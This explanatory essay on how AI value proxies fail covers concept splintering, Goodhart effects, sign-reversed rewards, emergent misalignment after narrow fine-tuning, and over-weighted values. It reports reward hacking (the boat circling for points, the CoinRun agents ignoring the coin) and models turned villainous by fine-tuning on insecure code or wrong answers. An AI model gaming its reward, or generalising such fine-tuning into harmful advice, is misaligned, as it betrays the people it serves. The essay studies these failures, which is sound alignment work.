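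Franklin and colleagues call this model splintering, the breakdown of a concept when its usual features no longer occur together. A value stated in terms of that concept splinters too. They think any concept outside mathematics can splinter, because each refers to a collection of correlated features. *Value generalisation theory of change* makes the related point that goals such as saving lives or making money are defined by features of somebody's model of the world, and a better model may not contain those features in the same form.

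Armstrong illustrates the mechanism with a factory, borrowed from Yudkowsky, that handles only red smooth cubes and blue furry eggs. Suppose each cube is worth one point and each egg nothing. An AI could have learned to reward redness or smoothness, or any mixture

a × red + b × smooth, with a + b = 1,

where each feature counts as 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. Every such mixture gives the right score to everything in the factory. Then a red furry object arrives, and its score is a. That is 1 if the AI rewards only redness, and 0 if it rewards only smoothness. With a = 3 and b = −2, the object scores 3, while a smooth blue one scores −2. The rules for the garden disagreed about larger amounts of a familiar thing, and these disagree about a new combination of familiar features, but the choice is just as open.

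Armstrong says that a value splinters when its natural extensions disagree about new cases. He includes only natural extensions because one can always construct a rule such as "count every red object except this one", and allowing such rules would make every value splinter at once. He admits that this part of the definition is loose. Deciding which extensions are natural takes a judgement much like deciding which programming languages are reasonable.

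Learning systems do fail in this way. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may learn only to tell white from green, because that is the simplest difference between the two sets. They also cite a real classifier that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images, but had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. In the video game CoinRun, AI agents were trained with the coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

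The designers of these systems could have said immediately what they wanted, so more examples or more feedback would have helped. Other cases are new to people as well as to the AI. *Beyond the human training distribution* considers whether an AI in charge of a company should create living teddies. Most people have never faced such a question and would use analogies, such as the use of human tissue or the relation between master and servant, which suggest different answers. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't described in enough detail from preferences that are not yet defined. More feedback can supply missing detail, but people asked about living teddies may form the preference while answering.

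Armstrong extends a concept beyond its usual range by looking at its web of connotations, the other concepts that normally vary with it. People who prefer "natural" products often assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, although the word doesn't mean any of those things. In a world where nobody can say which products are natural, an AI could still look for ones that are healthy and don't pollute.

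The right way to extend a preference to a new case depends on why the person holds it. Some opponents of genetic modification object only to the technique, and would accept the same crop if breeders produced it by selection. Others are wary of changing living things that much by any method. The two groups may buy the same food today, so an AI would have to know their reasons to tell them apart.

Conscious plants are a more extreme case. Many people would have an opinion about how we should treat plants that turned out to be conscious, but Armstrong asks whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense we understand. He would give less weight to opinions about such cases, even when the person feels certain, because the concepts may no longer be connected in the usual ways. The designer's judgement would then override the person's own confidence.

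The word "conscious" may be just as unsettled. In *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness*, Maher argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether plants are conscious. Most people who know the subject say they are not and a few say they are, but nearly everyone assumes that there is a fact of the matter. On Maher's view, people who correctly call a creature conscious tacitly rely on many empirical correlations, which helps explain why the word has no determinate application to plants. If he is right, an AI instructed to protect conscious beings could not find out whether to protect plants just by studying them more closely, and somebody would have to decide whether to extend the word to them.

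### What counts as failure without complete true values

Armstrong thinks happiness will splinter too. Happy people today mostly have friends, good health, some freedom and a continuous stream of experience. He thinks there is no answer yet to whether a being without continuous experience could be happy, and he expects people to choose one. But he thinks some answers are clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

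Charlie Steiner goes further in a series of essays on Goodhart's law and AI, denying that people contain a complete set of true values. Most accounts of the law compare a proxy with such values. He argues that a person is a physical system, and that any claim about her values depends on choices about how to describe her, such as what to do when she gives different answers on different days.

When Steiner says that he likes dancing, he describes himself as someone whose day consists of activities. When he says that he likes the taste of sugar, he describes himself as someone who has brief sensations. He considers both descriptions legitimate and neither the one true model of him. Such descriptions are mostly consistent in ordinary life but can conflict completely in strange situations. He thinks no further fact about the person settles which is right.

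Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives this view some support, but it shows only that behaviour doesn't reveal a person's preferences, which might still be definite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. A person with such values could know herself perfectly and still have no ranking of two options.

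If people have no complete set of true values, it is less clear what it means for a proxy to fail. Steiner answers this by comparing different models of the same person. In his version of Goodhart's law, an AI pursues the values it finds in one model to the point where that model diverges from other reasonable ones, especially those that people find obvious when they talk about what they want. Familiar examples still count as failures under this definition. OpenAI once trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, using the game's score as its reward. The boat circled to collect bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. In any reasonable model of the designers, they wanted it to finish.

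Steiner's view changes how an AI should treat disagreement between models. He imagines ten models of somebody's taste in food, nine of which rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10 while the last rates it at 1,000. If exactly one model were true and each was equally likely, an AI using the usual method would average the scores, get 101.8, and serve the meal. Steiner thinks all ten may be acceptable descriptions of the same person, so the AI should lean towards the low scores and not serve it. He doesn't expect there to be undiscovered, extremely good outcomes where the models disagree wildly, because the idea of a preference has broken down there. Someone who believes in true values could also refuse to serve the meal, since a score of 1,000 out of 10 is almost certainly an error. The two views therefore lead to different actions less often than the example suggests.

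Steiner also has to specify which models are reasonable, because, as in the formula with k, the models conflict on everything outside the familiar range if all of them count. To choose among them, he relies on meta-preferences, including people's views about how an AI should interpret them. A man who likes both sugar and dancing would reject an AI that kept him at home eating sugar forever, because he objects to that way of combining his wishes. Steiner acknowledges that learning meta-preferences involves many unsolved problems, that there is no settled method for comparing preferences across models, and that an AI's final values depend partly on its starting point.

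The best reason to keep a notion of target values is that the models people find reasonable at a given time may all be wrong. In Arbital's example of the ancient Greeks, every description the Greeks could give of their own values might have included glorious death in battle as worth pursuing. An AI that compared only those descriptions would have found no failure. We need a further standard to call the result a failure, such as what the Greeks would have endorsed after learning more and reflecting. Steiner could add models of those wiser Greeks to the comparison, but he would then have to explain why those models should count for more than the others, probably by appealing to something very like target values.

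Target values can be incomplete and still allow a reversal, which requires only one comparison on which people's wishes are clear, even if their wishes are undefined in many other cases. Armstrong takes roughly this position. He says that an AI would construct a person's preferences rather than discover them, and that it could do so in many ways. But he thinks a good construction would rule out an AI that ended all meaningful human contact to prevent the pain it sometimes causes, since most people plainly don't want total loneliness.

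The same reasoning applies to the garden. If the woman has never thought about seven trees and could reasonably come to like or dislike them, neither Rule A nor Rule D has failed yet. Rule B has, because nothing she might plausibly come to think about trees would make seven worth twelve times as much as three.

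## Reversal of a value's sign

Suppose a family values a week at the coast at 5 points, a week in the hills at 4, staying at home at 0 and a cruise at −3. A booking AI that gives the hills 5 and the coast 4 ranks them in the wrong order but reverses neither sign, so the family still gets a holiday it likes. An AI that gives the cruise 8 reverses the sign of its value and will book a holiday the family likes less than staying at home.

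A utility function has no natural zero, so an exact definition needs a baseline, such as what would happen if the system did nothing. Let U be the target values, P the proxy's score and s the baseline. The proxy reverses an outcome x if

[U(x) − U(s)] × [P(x) − P(s)] < 0.

With staying at home as the baseline, the product for the cruise is −3 × 8 = −24. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues use a wider notion, misspecification, which covers any proxy that fails to preserve the true order of preference. Swapping the coast and the hills is enough to make a proxy misspecified, so almost every proxy is. A complete reversal is the other extreme, where P is −U and every good outcome scores as bad.

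A proxy can end up favoring worse outcomes over better ones in at least four ways. The rule behind it may reverse direction outside the familiar range, as the garden quadratic did when it gave seven trees a negative value. Heavy selection can leave a shortlist in which options with higher scores tend to have lower value. A system can reason from harmless premises to a terrible conclusion, and a programmer can get a sign wrong.

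### Shortlists that run backwards

A wrong curve in a fitted rule is at least in a definite place, and one question about seven trees would expose it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a proxy that tracks its goal well overall but ranks its own top scorers backwards, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. With the score M again equal to the true value G plus an error, they keep only the highest-scoring options and calculate the correlation between M and G among them. If the error is independent of the true value, the result depends on the two tails:

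| True value | Error | Correlation among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Positive, shrinking very slowly towards 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Exactly 0 beyond a certain threshold |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Negative, then back towards 0 |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Negative, then back towards 0 |

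A power law is a heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding x falls like a fixed power of x, such as 1/x⁴. Suppose grant proposals have true values between 0 and 1, each score is the true value plus an error with a 1/x⁴ tail, and a funder shortlists proposals that score at least 4. A worthless proposal needs an error of at least 4 to be shortlisted, and such errors average about 5.3, so the worthless proposals on the shortlist have an average score of about 5.3. A perfect proposal needs an error of at least 3, and such errors average 4, so the perfect proposals on the shortlist have an average score of 5. A funder who picked the highest scorer would do slightly worse than one who drew from the shortlist at random.

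This reversal can happen at modest levels of selection. For power-law errors and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can be counterproductive when the selected fraction is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. At ρ = 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The reversal takes much stronger selection if very good options also follow a power law, even one with a thinner tail than the error's. In one such example, the harm appeared only at about the top one in four million.

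In all of these cases, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, the expected true value falls at worst to the average of all the options, so none is a reversal relative to a random choice. To get a worse result, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to let the error depend on the true value. In their example, no option is worth more than 0, and the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is slightly thicker for worse options. The density of large errors of size x falls like 1/x⁵ for an option worth 0 and like 1/x^4.1 for an option worth −9. This small difference, which a check of the errors' mean and variance at every level of true value would miss, is enough to make the expected true value fall without limit as the required score rises.

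Real values could have this pattern. The error is M − G, so a catastrophic outcome that gets an ordinary score has a very large error. If the worst outcomes are more extreme than the best ones, most of the largest errors will come from terrible outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this discussion somewhat speculative, because their theorems about tails assume independence, which probably doesn't hold here.

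They also built a small simulation of a system that recommends content and gradually changes its users' tastes. They used a test to compare 100,000 settings of the system. The test gave a user's original taste as much weight as 50 past recommendations, when its true weight was only 5. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. They don't claim that this toy model is compelling evidence about practice, but it does show how a test on fixed users can fail once the system starts to change them.

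### Harmless premises

A system can also reverse a value by reasoning from preferences that nobody would dispute. Armstrong's AI that ends human contact to prevent pain is one example. In another of his examples, bad extrapolation combines preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth into "kill everyone". Armstrong doesn't give the steps, but they are easy to supply. Pain, coercion and stunted growth are all bad, and every life contains some of each. People who don't exist suffer none of them, so a world without people scores best.

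The premises are partial preferences, which hold everything else fixed. A man may prefer a friendship without quarrels to the same friendship with quarrels, but that preference doesn't cover ending the friendship, which would remove much more than the quarrels. Suppose his friend's company is worth 6 points to him and the quarrels take away 2, so the friendship is worth 4 overall. A system that has generalised only his dislike of quarrels scores the friendship at −2 and solitude at 0, so it recommends solitude. Its indifference to company reverses the sign of the friendship's value. A single failure can belong to more than one of the three categories, because they describe what an extrapolation does to a value, not why.

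Armstrong's main defence is to include all of a person's preferences in the synthesis. Most people have a strong preference against killing everyone, which would push the total away from that conclusion. He also argues that if people can plainly see that total loneliness is bad, a very intelligent AI can see it too. A reader objected that the AI's intelligence can't ensure that a separate procedure gives it the right goals. Armstrong replied that this part of his argument was about how well an AI could approximate a sound definition of someone's preferences. That part therefore offers no protection if the definition is faulty.

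Armstrong's discount for opinions about extreme situations weakens the defence, because the end of humanity is about as extreme as a situation can be. He would also slightly penalise ambiguous extreme situations, which helps, but the penalty might not outweigh small pains summed over billions of lives. The preference against killing everyone would therefore have to be exempt from the discount.

### An error of sign

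The clearest documented reversal was an accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used human ratings to train a language model to continue passages in a positive tone. They combined the reward with the usual penalty for moving too far from natural language. While reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward.

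On its own, they write, such a mistake would usually produce incoherent text. This bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two errors together left the model with a strong incentive to write fluently. In effect, training maximised

−reward − λ × KL divergence.

The raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest a mechanism that would let any rater halt training. It would be similar to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line.

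The episode is a single anecdote without measurements, but it shows that a reversal is severe only when the rest of the system works. The reward model had accurately learned what people disliked, and the penalty kept the output readable, so the reversed system could produce what Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad output". The instruction meant to keep explicit text out steered the reversed system towards it, because that text received the lowest scores.

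### Emergent misalignment

Training a finished language model a little further, which is called fine-tuning, can also make it behave badly on subjects the new training didn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

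To measure the effect, Betley and colleagues had another model rate every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found misalignment in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for coding. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational material.

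Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it extends well beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when the grader rewarded incorrect answers.

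These models might have acquired reversed values, or they might have adopted a different character. A model with completely reversed values should look for the worst answer to every question. The reported answers are more like a stock villain's. When the OpenAI team asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. These suggestions are criminal, but they answer the question. In Betley and colleagues' tests, most answers did not count as misaligned.

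The models' internal activity also supports the idea that the harmful fine-tuning changed their character. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find features that became more active after the fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, and the strongest of these corresponded to a toxic persona. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the bad behaviour. The reasoning text of some models also described the model as having a "bad boy" persona.

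Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a related experiment at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks became more broadly misaligned. The broader misalignment disappeared when Anthropic's researchers first trained the model on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour. A model seems to infer what kind of character it is from what it has learned to do.

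Nadaf tested this account on one model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, he located a set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the misalignment can be separated from that behaviour. The educational control also failed in his model's written answers. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the same code with an educational framing.

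Other researchers doubt parts of this account. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI team found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the generalisation is surprising relative to the original model, and criticises earlier explanations for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and depends on minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from differences in answer length. The OpenAI team had reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed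 the misalignment caused by insecure code, and other groups should repeat that experiment while controlling for answer length.

A reward model allows a more direct test of whether values can reverse, because it only scores answers and doesn't play a character. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two leading open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers in one subject, either medicine or finance. They labelled the harmful answer in every pair as the better one, a deliberate sign error confined to that subject. They then tested the models on advice in seven other subjects, including law, home safety and relationships.

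Before this training, the Llama-based model never scored a harmful answer above a sound one. Afterwards, it did so in 86% of the pairs from other subjects if it had trained on medicine, and in 97% if it had trained on finance. The rates were much lower on the eight open-ended questions from the original study, at 17% and 37% respectively. They also varied greatly by question, with 69% and 90% for one about a husband but 0% and 3% for one about historical figures. The model's overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points, from 83.8 to 79.0 or 78.5, so a routine check could easily miss the change.

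The original model scored sound advice about 37 points above harmful advice on average, while the retrained versions scored harmful advice about 3 points above sound advice. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. Its average gap also shrank to about 3 points, but it still favoured sound advice. Narrow training therefore shrank the gap as a side effect, and the harmful labels reversed its sign.

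Puri and Prakash also trained ordinary language models on the same pairs. One of their methods taught a Llama model to assign a higher probability to the harmful answer in about 70% of test pairs. But when models trained this way wrote their own answers to the open-ended questions, none of the 800 answers was misaligned. A model's ranking of answers can therefore reverse without any visible change in its character. A change of character still explains the villainous language models better than a reversal does, but "reversal" accurately describes what happened to the reward models on some subjects.

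### What the opposite of a value is

One way to define a complete reversal is to put a minus sign in front of the utility function. Someone who wanted a universe full of happiness would then want one full of suffering. But Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out that "the opposite of my values" is ambiguous when those values refer to the person who holds them.

Suppose Anna wants people who share her values to thrive and people with different values to suffer. After the sign of this value flips, she wants people like her to suffer and people unlike her to thrive. If "like her" refers to her old values, she now wants her former friends to suffer. If it refers to her new values, her former friends are now unlike her, so she still wants them to thrive.

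Values that depend on other people's values raise a similar problem, because two people's wishes can refer to each other in a circle. One reader suggested that reversing a real person's values would be dull, because people don't have utility functions and someone whose brain had its rewards and punishments swapped would probably just die early.

An AI's goals could contain the same ambiguity. If an AI wants to satisfy "whoever shares my goals", it is unclear whom it would harm if the sign were flipped. The ambiguity disappears when the goal describes states of the world without mentioning the AI. A function that assigns a number to every possible future has a precise opposite, and this is the case Yudkowsky worries about.

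### Keeping a full account of human values out of early systems

Let V be an exact account of human values, and suppose it gives a flourishing future 100 points, an empty universe 0 and a universe of endless torment −100. An AI with an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, might kill everyone because people are in its way, leaving a score of about 0. An AI that maximised −V would aim for −100. It would have a reason to keep people alive, and it could use V to work out how to make their lives as bad as possible. A more accurate account of human values would let it get closer to the worst outcome.

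Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* sets out Yudkowsky's response. A hyperexistential risk is the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky proposes that no simple error should be able to turn an AI design into a system that would produce such an outcome. A system that maximises V fails this test because a single flipped sign would make it maximise −V. Unless its designers have made it immune to threats, it is also open to extortion, and a blackmailer's most effective threat is to bring about the outcome with the lowest V.

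One apparent remedy is to add a decoy term W to the AI's goal. Under W, the worst possible event would be for a particular meaningless string of characters to appear on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone blackmailing the AI would also threaten to print the string. Yudkowsky rejects this version because a capable AI would notice that nobody would ever print the string if not for W, so it could prevent the printing by deleting W from its successor's goals. A better decoy would be an event that people don't care about but that would occasionally happen anyway, with a weight small enough that the AI wouldn't neglect V to prevent it.

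Yudkowsky prefers to leave V out of early systems. He would build an AI that performs limited tasks and avoids affecting the world in ways its operators have not approved. Such an AI would not need to know which outcomes are worse than death, and reversing its goal would not reveal them. It could still destroy the world if its internal limits failed. Yudkowsky accepts that risk as unavoidable in any system powerful enough to be of much use. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target than destroying the world, so he thinks designers can keep well away from them.

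The 2019 bug supports this reasoning on a small scale. The reversed model wrote explicit text because the raters had marked it as worse than other failures. Had they given gibberish the same lowest rating, the flipped reward would not have favored explicit text over gibberish. Yudkowsky suggests something similar for an AI that learns from examples labelled by people, who could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". A reversed system would then have no reason to prefer torment to death, but no reason to avoid torment either, so the protection depends on torment being harder to produce by accident than death.

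One reader of the proposal could not imagine how an AI could learn what people value without learning as much about what they disvalue, since to value something is to prefer it to something else. Current reward models do learn from such comparisons. Designers could leave the worst outcomes out of the comparisons, but the model would still give those outcomes some score if it encountered them. Another reader pointed out that an AI that can't distinguish death from worse outcomes would not help a severely ill person who begged to die, and would have no preference if it had to choose between extinction and something worse.

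A further difficulty is that language models learn from human writing, which already describes what people fear most. Vetter and colleagues' villains came from ordinary web text, not from a designer. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with an AI's goals, and a model can know about cruelty without pursuing it. But training on a few thousand bad examples can make a model act on that knowledge. So far, this has led to advice about robbing banks, but nothing close to the opposite of human values. The research therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that good and bad designs can be close together, but gives much less support to the fear that a small error would lead to the worst possible outcome.

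The proposal also conflicts with Armstrong's defence against bad inferences, which depends on including everything people care about, especially their strongest objections. Leaving those objections out makes a sign error less dangerous but bad inferences more likely. Whether to leave them out depends on the AI's purpose. An AI that only designs medicines can work from a list of approved effects, without an account of what makes life worth living. An AI that has to extend human preferences to cases nobody has judged needs to know what people dread, because much of what they want is to avoid it.

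## Amplification of one value over the rest

A mother who sells her house to pay for her child's operation gives the child's health enormous weight. If she would still do it after seeing everything she lost, she has a strong concern that an AI acting for her should respect. Suppose instead that the AI keeps the child indoors until eighteen because every trip outside carries a small risk of injury. The AI is right that she wants her child to be safe, but she would never have given up the child's friends, school and fresh air to reduce that risk.

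Amplification is therefore a mistake about a value's weight, which is how much of other things someone would give up for a little more of that value. An extrapolation makes this mistake when it gives the value a weight far above any that the person would accept, even on reflection. An unusually high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. The first campaigners against slavery gave one cause more weight than most of their contemporaries thought sensible, and few people would now call that an error.

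### Linear and diminishing returns

A rate can be right for small trades and badly wrong for large ones. Suppose a town has £12 million to divide between clinics, schools and parks, and its residents care slightly more about clinics than schools, and slightly more about schools than parks. An AI might score each budget with the linear sum

1.1c + 1.0s + 0.9p,

where c, s and p are the millions spent on each. An even split scores 12, but spending everything on clinics scores 13.2, so the AI closes every school and park. If its designers raise the weight on schools from 1.0 to 1.11, the whole budget moves to schools.

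In a real town, the first clinic saves many lives and the twentieth has few patients. Logarithms are one way to represent such diminishing returns:

1.1 ln c + 1.0 ln s + 0.9 ln p.

The best budget now divides the money in proportion to the weights, with £4.4 million for clinics, £4 million for schools and £3.6 million for parks. Raising the weight on schools to 1.11 moves less than £0.3 million to them. With square roots, the best budget would divide the money in proportion to the squares of the weights, giving about £4.8 million, £4 million and £3.2 million. Maximizing any such concave sum, in which each extra pound adds less than the one before, tends to spread the money.

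Diminishing returns don't repair a weight that is badly wrong, however. If the AI gives clinics a weight of 11 instead of 1.1, the logarithmic budget spends about £10.2 million on them and less than £1 million on each of the others. Schools and parks get anything at all only because a logarithm falls without limit as spending approaches zero. With the milder formula

20 ln(1 + c) + 1.0 ln(1 + s) + 0.9 ln(1 + p),

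clinics take the whole budget again.

### When putting everything on one value is reasonable

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong argues that some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is the best available. He imagines a robot on a row of three squares. There is a 50.1% chance that it is rewarded for time spent in the left square and a 49.9% chance that it is rewarded for time in the right, and it can't learn anything more about which is true. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever, so a tiny difference in probability makes the right square irrelevant to its behaviour.

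Someone who cared only about the right square should have accepted this policy before she knew the probabilities. If each square was equally likely to turn out to be the more probable one, a robot that goes to the more probable square and stays there gives her an even chance of about 100 points over 100 turns, or 50 on average. A robot that keeps walking from end to end spends half its turns in the middle and gives her about 25.

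Armstrong concludes that people need not unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold. The AI must weigh all the candidate reward functions by their probability, instead of maximising only the most likely one. The ideal function must be among the candidates, without a penalty on its probability. The candidates must be on a common scale, and the AI must account for any diminishing returns in the ideal function.

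Weighing all the candidate values makes a difference when a compromise exists. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 under the left-hand hypothesis and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected value is about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for staying on the left, so a robot that averages will choose it. But averaging can make one side worse off. If a square is worth 1.5 under the first hypothesis and −0.1 under the second, its expected value is about 0.70, and the robot goes there. Armstrong expects this to happen more when the candidate values oppose each other than when they merely compete for resources.

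A common scale matters because some candidates are much easier to satisfy than others. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that it should improve people's lives, which could earn 10 points, and 1% sure that it should instead raise a number labelled "flourishing" in a database, which could earn a million. The expected scores are 9.9 and 10,000, so the AI works on raising the number. Dividing each candidate's score by its highest possible value changes the expected scores to 0.99 and 0.01. The same problem arises with the strange meal that one of Steiner's ten models rated at 1,000. Armstrong says that rescaling removes this problem entirely, though every standard method introduces small distortions of its own.

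To show the effect of diminishing returns, he changes the robot's reward so that, after n turns in a square, another turn there is worth 1/(ln n + 1). This value falls slowly, to about 0.13 after 1,000 turns, but the best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, however unlikely either hypothesis is. The robot may still take a very long time to cross. If it is 99% sure of the left square, another turn there remains more valuable than a first turn on the right for more than 10⁴² turns.

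Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart effects partly because they tacitly know that their values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. More generally, two small changes may together leave the world exactly as good as before, but the same changes made a million times larger will typically make it much worse. A reader objected that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that candidates whose returns diminish most slowly would dominate the average. Armstrong proposed rescaling those candidates too.

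He considers the condition on probability the hardest to meet. Learning systems often favour simple hypotheses, and human values are probably not simple. If a system halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description, an account of human values that is 20 bits longer than a crude account starts with about a millionth of the crude account's probability. Averaging then gives the crude account nearly all the influence, even though the system has followed the rules of probability.

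### A wish that raises its own weight

People can also prefer simplicity for its own sake, and this causes a problem in Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences, where meta-preferences adjust the weights of other preferences. In his example, somebody wishes for a simple moral system. That wish is itself simple, so a method that gives simple preferences extra weight will strengthen it, and the stronger wish will then increase the weight of simple preferences further.

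Whether the loop runs away depends on its strength. Suppose the wish starts with a weight of 2, and every simple preference, including the wish itself, receives a bonus of half the wish's current weight. Its weight then follows

new weight = 2 + 0.5 × old weight,

and goes from 2 to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. The method has doubled the weight although the person's feelings haven't changed. If the bonus is one and a half times the current weight, the sequence is 2, 5, 9.5, 16.25 and so on without limit, until the wish for simplicity overrides everything else she cares about.

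The wish "I want complexity in my values" undermines itself because it is a simple preference, so a method that penalises simple preferences reduces its weight. If the penalty equals the wish's current weight, the weight falls from 2 to 0. The penalty is then also 0, so the weight returns to 2 and the cycle repeats forever.

Armstrong's solution is to order meta-preferences and let each act only on those below it. The wish for simplicity can then raise the weight of a simple rule about honesty, but its own weight stays at 2. He would also let a person ask for extra weight on simple preferences, but not demand that the final utility function be simple. Preferences that refer to themselves, or to each other in a circle, don't fit in such an order, and he leaves them as an open problem. A common example is that people tend to reject values that others impose on them, which might include any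 values that a machine announces as theirs.

The order stops the loop but doesn't settle how simple a person's values should be. Some philosophers want a simple moral theory and will accept its strange consequences. Armstrong would let their synthesis reflect that, because they give simplicity that weight themselves. The same theory would be an amplification in someone who found tidy principles only mildly attractive.

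### Hostile preferences and a powerful AI

The amplified value could also be a harmful one, such as a wish to hurt other people. Such wishes usually do limited damage because few people hold them, and the law and the victims can resist. An AI that acts on everyone's preferences could remove those limits. Armstrong suggests deleting these wishes before combining different people's preferences, and thinks there are strong game-theoretic reasons to do so.

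Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, criticizes a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in which a simulated parliament settles disagreements. His paper is *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched such a parliament in 2009 for a different purpose, and Arbital later adopted it. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They must act as if a random draw among the votes will decide the result, so they treat a proposal with 1% of the votes as having a 1% chance of winning. Without that rule, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

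Cederborg imagines a small group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Let the best future be worth 1 to the heretics and an empty one 0. If the two sides fail to agree, each votes for its favourite outcome, and the heretics' expected value depends on how many fanatics there are and how bad the punishment is:

| Share of fanatics | Value of the punishment to heretics | Heretics' expected value without a deal |
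|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | 0.98 |
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 |
| 0.1% | −100 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | −10,000 | −9.0 |

The heretics will accept any deal that is better for them than the value in the last column. If value is proportional to resources, the fanatics in the first row can demand about 2% of everything in return for dropping their threat, and those in the second row can demand all of it. In the last row, the heretics would vote for a lesser punishment as bad as −8, and the fanatics would agree if they preferred the certainty of that punishment to a tiny chance of the worst one. Cederborg expects the last row to be the realistic one, because a very capable AI could invent punishments far worse than anything people can comprehend.

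The fanatics don't have to be religious, and nobody has to bluff. In a milder example from the discussion of his post, Cederborg describes a man who wants everyone else punished but would settle for extra resources. The more severe the punishment he wants, the more resources he receives.

He also compares two animal rights activists who behave identically in public. Todd wants less suffering, while Jeff wants people to be morally pure and is patient with meat-eaters only because he thinks they are misinformed. If Jeff learned that many of them would keep eating meat after hearing and reflecting on all the facts, he would want them punished. The parliament gives Jeff far more influence than Todd. Extrapolation may even create Jeff's hostility, since it gives him the knowledge that ends his patience.

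### Replies to Cederborg

Yudkowsky accepts the objection in a note quoted by a reviewer of Cederborg's post. He uses the figures in the table's second row and agrees that they are more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random draw. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliable enough to implement the proposal. The weakness went unnoticed for years, which supports Cederborg's broader point that people are bad at judging such goals in advance.

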